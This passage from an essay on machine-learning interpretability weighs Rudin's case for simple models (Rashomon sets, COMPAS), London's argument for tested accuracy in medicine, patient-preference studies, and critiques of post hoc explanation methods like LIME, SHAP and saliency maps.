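One county's data cannot show that simple models will do well elsewhere. Rudin's more general argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. For example, if the allowed margin is one percentage point and the best model is wrong 33% of the time, the set contains every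 model of that kind that is wrong at most 34% of the time.

Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument for this, which a map can illustrate. Each point on the map is a model, and models that make similar predictions are close together. The villages are the simple models, and the Rashomon set is a region containing the accurate ones. Suppose every point is within 10 km of a village. If a circle with a radius of 10 km fits inside the region, the village nearest its centre must also be inside, so at least one simple model is accurate. If four such circles fit without overlapping, at least four simple models are accurate.

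The argument depends on the assumption that a large set of accurate models will include a simple one. This holds if simple models can come close to any complicated one, which is plausible when the inputs are age and prior offences. No short list of rules about pixels comes close to a network that recognises tumours, so in that case even a very large set of accurate models could lack a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) states the conditions under which researchers can prove that a simple, accurate model exists before they look for it.

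The whole set is usually impossible to measure, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large. On the Florida data, rule lists, random forests and a hand-made questionnaire all reach about the same accuracy, which suggests a large set.

### The theory since 2025

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, helps clarify where the argument applies by tracing large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, two men with the same age and history may have different outcomes only because a police officer happened to be near one of them. A very flexible model learns such accidents from the training data and then does worse on new people. The analyst responds by restricting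 the search to simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. If a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so there is a right answer for a complicated model to learn. For noisy problems, she thinks neural networks cannot do much better than simple models, however large they become. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than a general preference for simplicity. It covers loans, bail and many medical risk scores, but it gives much less reason to expect a simple replacement for a network that reads X-rays.

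Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin replies that he was comparing complicated models with straight-line formulas and with decision trees from a 1984 algorithm that did not search for the best tree. Her own view came from a project she joined in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Using records that went back to the 1880s, no complicated method did better than a simple weighted formula. The electrical engineers could read the formula, and their comments helped her team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions. A black box trained on the corrected data might have improved too, so the benefit came from having a readable model during development, and not necessarily from using one afterwards.

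Even if a good simple model exists, someone has to find it. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, presents an algorithm that finds nearly all the accurate small decision trees for a dataset, far faster and with far less memory than earlier methods. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each branch. For each possible question, the algorithm quickly estimates how good the rest of the tree could be and drops the question if the estimate is too poor, so it can miss a few good trees.

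The user then chooses from what is left. A court might look for a tree that ignores sex, or the one that treats two groups most equally, and would know that the choice reduced accuracy very little. Heile and colleagues cite estimates that even a large Rashomon set is only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all the possible models, so a person would almost never find a good tree by chance, even if there are many.

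This abundance creates a difficulty for Rudin's position as well. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares good models of several types and finds that they can differ substantially in which features matter most. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) treats such structural differences as unavoidable when many models fit the same data. A defendant might therefore be high-risk under one tree and low-risk under another that is just as accurate. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But the defendant may reasonably ask why the court chose the tree that counted against him, and the court cannot justify that choice by accuracy. Black boxes raise the same problem, except that nobody can see the alternatives.

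Some researchers are trying to extend the approach to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of many equally good networks, and that another training run might have produced one that works quite differently inside. Its solution is to restrict which of these networks training can produce. Rudin's argument about noise does not guarantee that language models can be restricted this way without performing worse, so the method has to be judged by its results.

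### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin suggests two rules. The first would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway might be guilty of something like false advertising. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether the black box was worth having.

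The first rule would probably remove COMPAS from the courts if data from other counties gave the same result as the Florida data. But it doesn't specify who has to look for the interpretable model. A vendor could avoid finding one by not looking, and a regulator would need data and skilled staff to show that one exists. "Equally well" also needs a definition, since a difference of half a percentage point in one county could easily be chance.

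The second rule addresses the first of these problems by making the vendor try to build an interpretable model, but the vendor would have good reason to do it badly. Rudin herself complains that researchers put less effort into tuning the methods they want to beat, and a company with a product to sell is unlikely to be more scrupulous. The rule would work better if an independent team built the comparison model, or if the vendor had to share its data with anyone who wanted to try to build a better one.

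### Objections and replies

Interpretable models can be expensive to build. They require harder computation and more help from experts in the field, and many organisations employ nobody who knows how to make them. Rudin answers that for high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is true for society, but a county that pays for the analyst may not bear the cost of the mistakes. Free software such as CORELS makes the computation easier but does little about the shortage of experts.

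Another objection is that people will manipulate a formula once they know it. Rudin replies that a good formula rewards real improvement, so someone who sets out to raise their credit score should become a better borrower. This works for paying bills on time but not for fraud detection, where a thief who knows that the bank checks payments above €500 will steal €499. In criminal justice, the short list may be harder to manipulate than the long questionnaire, because it is harder for defendants to lie about their age or record than about how easily they find work.

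Companies may also stop developing models if they cannot keep them secret. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS took years of research and that its owner could reasonably expect some protection. They reply that academics have always been willing to do this work for the courts, and Rudin suggests paying a developer a lump sum and publishing the model. She concedes that a broad ban could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help. Her lump-sum proposal suits problems with public data and a few inputs better than medical imaging, where collecting and labelling the scans may cost far more than designing the model.

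The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova raised a different problem, that a simple model may be no better than a black box at revealing bias from unrepresentative data. Rudin and colleagues think that simplicity often helps, but nobody could tell from the CORELS list alone whether Florida's police arrest some groups more readily than others. Other critics want courts to give up risk scores altogether. Rudin and colleagues answer that judges who decide without data are also black boxes, and are less consistent than risk scores.

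The philosopher Thomas Grote, who is sympathetic to Rudin, distinguishes two versions of her programme in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). The strong version uses only simple models, while the moderate one builds interpretable parts into neural networks. Grote thinks the strong version may not be feasible in medicine, where many of the most promising applications analyse images or use a very large number of predictors. He views the moderate version more favourably, and gives the example of a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare a new case with earlier ones.

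Rudin can accept most of this, since her own bird classifier is a network of the moderate kind. But then calling a model "interpretable" guarantees less. A radiologist can see that the network matched a patch of the mammogram with a patch from an earlier cancer, and can object if the two look nothing alike. The radiologist can't follow how the network calculated the similarity, because the network learned that measure itself. Unlike the three rules from Florida, such a network is too complex to work through by hand.

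Grote has since argued, with Oliver Buchholz, that developers can sometimes choose between accuracy and interpretability without a moral judgement, once they have specified where and why they will use the model. They say in *Shaking up the dogma* that a real trade-off exists only if nobody can have both and each option is better in some important way. By that definition, Rudin's first rule applies only where there is no trade-off. If the best interpretable model for detecting a cancer missed two more tumours in every hundred than the black box, the rule would allow the hospital to use the black box, and her second rule would only require the vendor to publish the difference.

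## The argument that tested accuracy matters more than explanation

Under Rudin's first rule, a hospital could use a black box that is more accurate than any interpretable model. Alex John London thinks the hospital would need a good reason not to use it. In 2019 he argued that critics of black boxes expect a kind of explanation from software that is often unavailable in medicine, and that patients may die if hospitals reject more accurate systems for the sake of such explanations.

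### Medicine without explanations

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain thickness of steel because engineers know the forces and materials well enough to calculate how the bridge will behave. Her explanation also lets others see which design choices are negotiable and blame her for avoidable mistakes. Aristotle called this kind of knowledge *techne* and contrasted it with the know-how of someone who has learned from experience that chicken is healthy but cannot say why. Medicine has traditionally counted as a *techne*, so people expect doctors to explain their decisions as engineers do.

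London replies that medical knowledge is far less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had much better evidence that the drug worked than of why it worked.

Medicine's explanations have also been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Many women had undergone the larger operation before clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one large trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died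 more often than those who did not, so researchers had to stop the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory about why they should work.

London's third point is that doctors' own judgement can be opaque too. Patients are often older or sicker than the people in drug trials, so a doctor has to adjust the trial results to fit them. She may be unable to say exactly how she does it, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different answer from the same facts. London sees little difference between this and an opaque model, except that researchers can run the model on thousands of cases, measure its errors and improve it.

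He concludes that trust should depend on how accurate a system is compared with the available alternatives. Without concrete assurance that patients gain something else in return for lower accuracy, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". A hospital that could show such a gain could therefore answer his objection.

London also thinks that a readable model can mislead. In one model, a negative test for cocaine predicted that a patient was more likely to return to hospital. The association may be useful for prediction, but it doesn't show what causes patients to return, or that taking cocaine would reduce their risk. A doctor who can read the model may be tempted to act on such associations as if they were causes. London similarly attributes a well-known error in a model of pneumonia deaths to a mismatch between the data and the decision.

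The mastectomy example is strong evidence against relying on an untested theory, but weaker evidence against the American Medical Association's position, which asks for an explanation as well as a test. London's argument is persuasive mainly when a hospital cannot have both.

### Hinton's surgeon and justified belief

In 2020, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, asked readers on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was a human with an 80% cure rate, and the other was an AI with a 90% cure rate that could not explain how it worked. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

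Most people would presumably say no, and Hinton's example is a good argument against a complete ban. But it assumes that the cure rate is known, which is the hardest thing to establish. A cure rate reflects everything that happens to the patient, whereas developers usually know only how often a model is right on old cases. The patient would also want to know whether the AI surgeon had operated on people as ill as she is, since a surgeon who takes easier cases will have a higher cure rate. Hinton also leaves out the option Rudin would recommend, an interpretable system with a 90% cure rate.

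The philosopher Juan Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma gave this intuition a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads 39 °C on a reliable thermometer is justified in believing that she has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works. Durán and Jongsma judge an algorithm's reliability by whether developers have verified and validated it, whether its results hold up under small changes in the assumptions, how well it and similar systems have performed in the past, and how experts in the field assess it. They add that an explanation from a second algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor then needs a reason to trust that algorithm too.

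They do not think that a justified belief settles what to do, since the doctor still has to ask what the patient wants.

One problem for any such account is that a process can be reliable overall but unreliable for a particular person. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 1,000 patients. It might be right for 837 of 900 patients with light skin (93%) but only 63 of 100 with dark skin (63%). A doctor who knows this is not justified in relying on the 90% figure for a dark-skinned patient. If nobody has checked, it is unclear whether she is justified. More detailed testing would reveal the gap, but only for groups that somebody thought to compare.

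### Testing for a stated use

London would have regulators restrict each system to particular tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, rather than let hospitals trust any model with a high score. He wants developers to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and to look for the conditions in which it starts to fail. Before hospitals adopt it, he thinks researchers should compare it with current practice in prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records, and should measure outcomes that matter to patients. He also wants audits to continue after adoption, as clinical practice changes.

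The restriction to a stated use matters even if the model never changes. Suppose a model flags 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The table compares its results for 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where 20% have cancer, with those for 1,000 people at a screening centre, where 1% do.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening centre |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 200 | 10 |
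| Cancers flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 8% |

A doctor at the clinic would have good reason to investigate every flag, while at the screening centre eleven of every twelve flags would be false alarms. The doctors can know this without understanding the model, but they need to know where it was tested and how common the disease is among their own patients.

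London believes that these limits also protect people from arbitrary power. If a hospital may use a system only for tasks at which it has proved to be the best option, nobody is subjected to it just because an expert favours it. But a trial protects patients as a group, and its results can't show whether the system was wrong about a particular patient.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different premises. For example, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommend thorough validation over current explanation methods.

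### How far the comparison with drugs holds

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends interpretable systems but calls the comparison with drugs a powerful argument against giving up opaque AI entirely. It lists other treatments that doctors adopted without understanding them, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy. But it points out that an opaque system can be acceptable and still be worse than one that doctors understand.

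A model also varies more than a drug. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but a model's input depends on the make of the scanner, how clerks code diagnoses and which tests local doctors tend to order. Its developer can also replace it with a new version at any time. A trial of last year's version in Boston may therefore be poor evidence about this year's version in a rural clinic. London's answer would be to test more widely and keep checking, which is sensible but expensive. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, note that performance varies between places of care, so local checks are needed for the foreseeable future, and that hospitals differ greatly in whether they can afford them. The hospitals least able to check an opaque model may be those whose patients differ most from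 the ones in the trial.

Another reason doctors can get by without knowing how lithium works is that they can watch what it does to each patient, which they can't do with many diagnostic models. A doctor who prescribes lithium can see over the following weeks whether the patient's mood improves, and she orders blood tests because the helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. If lithium does not suit the patient, she stops it. But when a model wrongly clears a scan, the mistake can go unnoticed until the tumour grows large enough to cause symptoms.

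The comparison with human judgement has a similar limit. Two radiologists who cannot explain their conclusions will still make somewhat different mistakes, so a second opinion is useful. If 500 hospitals use the same model, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same mistake again. On the other hand, a fault in one widely used model is easier to find than 500 separate bad habits, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. London is right that software is easier to test than doctors, but a hospital benefits only if somebody runs the tests.

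### Accuracy helps only if doctors act on it

Hatherley and colleagues object more directly, arguing that a less accurate system can save more lives if doctors are more willing to use it. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor believes the system's output, interprets it correctly and acts on it, and the patient agrees.

Suppose each of two systems examines the same 100 patients with cancer, and doctors treat only the patients whose flags they act on.

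| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 85 |
| Share of those flags that doctors act on | 80% | 95% |
| Patients treated | 72 | About 81 |

The black box is more accurate, but nine fewer patients get treatment with it. It would do better than the interpretable model only if doctors acted on more than about 90% of its flags (80.75 ÷ 90). Its advantage of five cancers disappears if doctors follow it about 6% less often than they follow the interpretable model.

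These numbers are invented, and they leave out false alarms. If each system also flags 50 healthy people and doctors act on those flags at the same rates, doctors using the interpretable model send seven or eight more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Doctors who ignore a fifth of a system's flags might also ignore mostly false ones, in which case their reluctance would do good. The interpretable model has a clear advantage only if it makes doctors more willing to act on correct flags without making them equally willing to act on false ones.

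Hatherley and colleagues have some evidence that doctors are reluctant to rely on AI. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it performs well. This aversion is most common among experts in the task and people who have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake. People are also more prone to it when they find the algorithm opaque. Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors do not always want the most accurate system. In interviews, some pathologists said they only wanted software to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then interpret themselves, so it did not have to be very accurate.

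They draw two conclusions from this. Developers have reason to build interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice, because a system that doctors ignore helps nobody. They also think the preference can be justified, because opacity makes it harder for a doctor to interpret an output and use it well. The first is good commercial advice, but it has to be weighed against training doctors to accept a better tool. If doctors refused to use an effective drug because they disliked its name, a hospital would try to change their minds before it bought a worse drug.

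London's proposal answers part of the objection. A prospective trial that measured patients' outcomes would count the 72 and the 81, because it would test the doctors and the system together. If patients did better with the interpretable model, London would have the concrete assurance he asks for and no reason to call choosing it a prejudice. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits and reject only a blanket preference for accuracy. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what hospitals should do before anyone has run such a trial. That was the usual situation in 2023, when Hatherley and colleagues wrote that there was no good evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients.

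The objection also does not apply when no doctor reviews the system's result. American regulators have cleared a technician-operated tool that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own. Nobody has to be persuaded to accept its diagnosis, though the patient still has to go to an eye clinic for treatment.

### What patients and the public choose

London's argument appeals to patients' interests, so it matters what patients would choose for themselves. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known evidence, which comes from two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The 18 members of each jury heard expert witnesses and debated for five days, then chose among three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, the second matched the expert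 and partly explained its decisions, and the third beat the expert but explained nothing. The table gives the votes of all 36 jurors.

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
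| Dealing with a suspected offender | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

Jurors thought a patient mainly needed to know that a kidney had been found, and one compared it to winning the lottery, where nobody asks about the order of the balls. In hiring, they thought accuracy mattered less because there was not necessarily one best person for a job, and a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were biased and that a wrong decision could affect someone for years. The jurors' views support London on medicine and Stoyanovich and colleagues on hiring.

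However, the organisers had called a kidney patient and a worker from a stroke charity to speak about the medical cases, while the witnesses on hiring and crime were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. The jurors therefore heard how an inaccurate decision would affect a patient, but not how it would affect a job applicant to be given no explanation for a decision.

A much larger survey appears to contradict the juries. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2% preferred a highly accurate AI whose decisions they could follow, and 29.8% preferred a more accurate one whose decisions they could not. Almost three-quarters wanted doctors and AI to diagnose together, with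 the doctor deciding.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. The patients chose between "high" and "higher" accuracy, so choosing an explanation seemed to mean giving up little accuracy. The jurors had to accept a system worse than a human expert if they wanted a full explanation. Both groups could reasonably share the view that an explanation is worth a small loss of accuracy but not a large one. Neither study establishes how large a loss people would accept.

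Choice experiments are better suited to that question. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary services that differ in several ways and work out from their choices how much each feature matters. Bracic and colleagues did this with 3,000 American adults, who chose between visits to a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash. Compared with an AI that did worse than a general practitioner, one that did better than a specialist raised the chance that people would choose a visit by about 32 percentage points. The other features mattered less:

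- a clinician at the visit, 18 points;
- training data that represented the American population, 12 points;
- approval by the FDA, or certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital, 11 points each;
- certification by the local hospital, 8 points.

People put performance first and also gave weight to outside checks, much as London would hope. But the experiment did not include explanation among the features, so it cannot show what people would have given up for it. Participants cared least about certification by the local hospital, although local checks are the ones that would show whether a system works on patients like them.

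Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this kind and found that effectiveness mattered most in 17 of 30 uses of AI. According to their table, only 11 of the studies included explainability. It ranked first in one, from South Africa, and last in another, from China. Such rankings depend heavily on the options offered. If accuracy ranges from 60% to 100% while the waiting time changes by half an hour, accuracy will almost certainly look more important.

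In some surveys, people cared more about who was responsible for a decision than about accuracy or explanation. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues found this in a Danish experiment, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) reports the same from Singapore, where responsibility accounted for 31.5% of people's choices and explainability for 27.7%. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* (2025), 82% of the patients who answered a question about AI in prostate cancer diagnosis thought it important to know who was ultimately responsible. They generally cared more about how the system had been tested, and how it compared with a pathologist, than about how it had been developed. These patients may accept a result without an explanation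 from the system, as long as a person is responsible for it.

Other patients are not willing to accept accuracy in place of explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability counted for more than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%), and 41.6% would not rely on an AI whose decisions neither they nor their doctor could trace. Participants in the German focus groups in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026) were split roughly in half over whether proven superior performance made a black box acceptable.

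Patients' reactions could also affect how many of them get treated. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 1,185 American adults about recommendations from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator and a doctor with AI that could not always explain its predictions. The odds that people would trust a recommendation, rather than distrust it, were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator, but the odds that they would follow it were only 16% lower. If 90% of people with a settled view would have followed a doctor with a calculator, 16% lower odds would mean that about 88% would follow a doctor with AI. That drop would not cancel the black box's advantage in the invented example, where the share of flags that doctors acted on fell from 95% to 80%. The participants did not learn how accurate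 each tool was, and some may have disliked the word "AI" more than the missing explanation.

People's answers may depend on whether they picture themselves as the patient. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Krügel, in *Ensuring Value-Based Patient Autonomy*, asked people to judge the trade-off between accuracy and explanation as a neutral observer, a physician or an affected patient. Those who took the patient's perspective favoured accuracy more strongly than the neutral observers. Bodenschatz and colleagues suspect that the people who lead public debate about AI, most of whom are not ill, overestimate how much patients want explanations. But the participants who answered as patients were only imagining an illness. Busch and colleagues surveyed real hospital patients, most of whom chose the system they could follow.

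Many of these studies also tell people that they have to choose between accuracy and explainability. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable. They then used a slider to trade one for the other, and they prioritized accuracy. Rudin would object that this trade-off doesn't exist for much of medicine's structured data.

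## The argument for keeping the black box and explaining it

Rudin would replace a black box with a model people can read, and London would use it without explanation if it did best in tests. Many developers hope to avoid this choice by keeping the most accurate model and adding post hoc explanations, so that doctors get reasons to compare with what they know about the patient. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues against this approach but describes it as close to a consensus among academics, governments and civil society groups. The approach also appeals to lenders, who must give refused applicants accurate reasons even if the model is a neural network.

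### How the main methods work

To make the simplest kind of saliency map, software calculates for each pixel how much the predicted probability of a tumour would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest effects and lays the colours over the scan. The calculation requires access to the network's parameters, but LIME and SHAP, the two methods McKinsey suggests to lenders, work with any model that someone can run on new cases.

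LIME builds a simple surrogate model that imitates the black box only for cases similar to the one being explained. Suppose a black box gives a 70-year-old woman a 20% risk of stroke. LIME generates perhaps a thousand imaginary patients who differ slightly from her in age, blood pressure and so on, and runs the black box on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the patients most like her most heavily. If blood pressure has a large weight in the sum, LIME lists it as a main reason for the prediction.

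LIME's explanation depends on how much its imaginary patients differ from the real one. Suppose the black box adds ten points of risk at age 75 and otherwise ignores age. For a 70-year-old patient, age will look irrelevant if the imaginary patients are aged 68 to 72, but important if they are aged 60 to 80.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither risk factor A nor B, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. SHAP divides the extra 50 percentage points between A and B by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

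| Order | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 40 (from 20% to 60%) |
| B first, then A | 30 (from 30% to 60%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The explanation assigns 20 points to A and 30 to B, which add up to 50. But it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from having both factors together, which a doctor would want to know. On their own, A adds 10 points and B adds 20, so one might expect a patient with both to have a risk of 40%. The other 20 points arise only from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally between the two factors.

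A second model might predict 10%, 30%, 40% and 60% for the same four patients. In this model A and B have no combined effect, yet SHAP would again assign 20 points to A and 30 to B. If a treatment removed A, the first model's prediction would fall to 30% and the second's to 40%, and the doctor could not tell from the explanation which to expect. Some software also reports the effect of each pair of factors, but a model with 20 factors has 190 pairs.

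Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice software takes shortcuts. It also has to estimate what the model would predict without, say, a patient's smoking history. It usually fills the gap with other patients' values, which can create impossible patients, such as a 30-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. The model's predictions for such patients may be meaningless, but they still affect the explanation.

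### The right output for the wrong reason

Rudin argues that a separate model built to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Since nobody knows which ones, she concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

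A developer can partly answer this objection by running both models on the patient in question and withholding the explanation if they disagree. SHAP's points always add up to the black box's output, so it always passes this check, but the example of the two models shows that passing guarantees little.

Rudin's other objection is harder to answer because it applies even when the two models agree. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In American data, both are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore match most of such a model's predictions with a rule based on race. But it would be false to explain that the model predicted an arrest because the defendant is black, since the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS.

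She suggests calling such results trends or summaries of predictions instead of explanations. A trend can still be useful. For example, a court might want to know that a tool gives black defendants higher scores, whichever inputs cause the difference. But the trend does not tell a defendant why he received his score.

The usual form of SHAP avoids this error. If the model doesn't use race, changing a defendant's race leaves the output the same, so race gets no credit. Another form fills gaps only with values from similar people, which avoids impossible people such as the 30-year-old with 40 years of smoking. But it can credit race, because knowing someone's race helps to predict the criminal history that the model does use. A developer has to choose between testing the model on impossible people and crediting factors the model doesn't use.

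### False understanding

Babic and colleagues say that post hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding". A second algorithm produces the explanation by imitating the black box's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced those outputs. A doctor who reads the explanation may feel that she understands the model but be no better at judging it. Changing a few pixels in a scan may also produce a very different explanation, and even experts may not know why. If a patient is harmed, investigators who rely on the explanation may look for the fault in the wrong place.

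They also warn regulators against requiring explanations. Developers would have to choose models that are easy to approximate, which might exclude the most accurate ones for images and genetic data.

Babic and colleagues think the need for an interpretable model depends on its use. For software that detects irregular heart rhythms, they would accept an unexplained black box if it was more accurate, and they want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. For software that decides who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it was somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance. They would not use a black box with an explanation attached in either case.

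They do suggest letting doctors and patients change the inputs and see how the output changes. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as telling a borrower that the bank would have approved her if she had owed €3,000 less, which is one of the methods they criticise. But someone who reruns the model sees its real output rather than an imitation. For one change at a time, this answers much of the complaint about faithfulness.

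*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), by Babic and Cohen, two of the same authors, extends the argument to law. It calls post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and objects that they are not unique. One method might attribute a borrower's refusal to her high debts and another to her recent house move, so she would not know what to change. Interpretable models do not entirely avoid this problem. The points score in the American lending example also gave two different lists of reasons, though anyone with the points could check both.

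In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued, as quoted by MIT News, that current explanation methods can describe broadly how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues defend explanation in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), but accept that this unreliability is a real risk for images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor will assume that the model recognised a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place.

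*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* calls this the interpretability gap, because the map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A dermatologist who finds an irregular border in the highlighted part of a photograph will tend to assume the model used it, even if a ruler lies across the same spot. In Rudin's example, a network's map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Developers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, so users rarely notice the resemblance.

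Radiologists have also done better than heat maps at locating disease on X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. A map that misses the tumour may misrepresent what the network relied on, or it may accurately show that the network relied on something else.

The same ambiguity affects a warning in the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that heat maps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner faults. If the network really does use the staples, the map has revealed a fault in the network. An auditor looking through thousands of maps would see the staples repeatedly, a pattern that a doctor with one patient's map can't see. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi similarly recommended explanations for auditing models, and said that doctors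 instead need a warning when the model is likely to be wrong.

### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what the model does, but argue that an approximation can still help. They see the black box problem as a collection of problems, and think critics are wrong to dismiss post hoc explanations for failing to solve all of them. Hatherley, who also co-wrote the defence of interpretable systems discussed earlier, sees no conflict in using several remedies.

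Hatherley and colleagues point out that scientists learn a great deal from models that are literally false. A map of an underground railway distorts distances but still shows passengers where to change trains. Similarly, an explanation that misdescribes a system's calculation might still help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's potassium rose. They regard this as a kind of functional understanding, which helps the doctor decide how much weight to give the output. They cite experiments in which explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, though critics cite others in which explanations made matters worse.

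Defenders of black-box models also suspect a double standard, since people rely on human experts whose stated reasons can be rationalisations too. But a doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions, and a bank can do the same with a loan officer, which isn't possible with a list of SHAP values.

Hatherley and colleagues admit one limit with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal to upgrade her company's computers. She blames the budget, but she actually fears the change would affect her own role. A lack of money would be a good reason to refuse, but her colleagues cannot use it to plan because she would still say no if the money appeared. A refused borrower has the same problem if she pays off her debts because a letter blamed them and the bank refuses her again. Unlike the manager's colleagues, the bank can test the explanation before it sends the letter by running the model with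 lower debts. If the answer stays the same, the bank should not suggest that paying off her debts alone would get her the loan.

Cinà and colleagues answer seven common criticisms. One is that users misread explanations. They reply that many researchers also misunderstand statistical significance tests, and that the remedy is to train people rather than abandon the tool. They also argue that a system can be both explained and tested. Because clinical trials are slow and expensive, they would use explanations to discard a medically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. London could accept this because it would make his trials more productive, although a model that looked implausible might turn out to be right.

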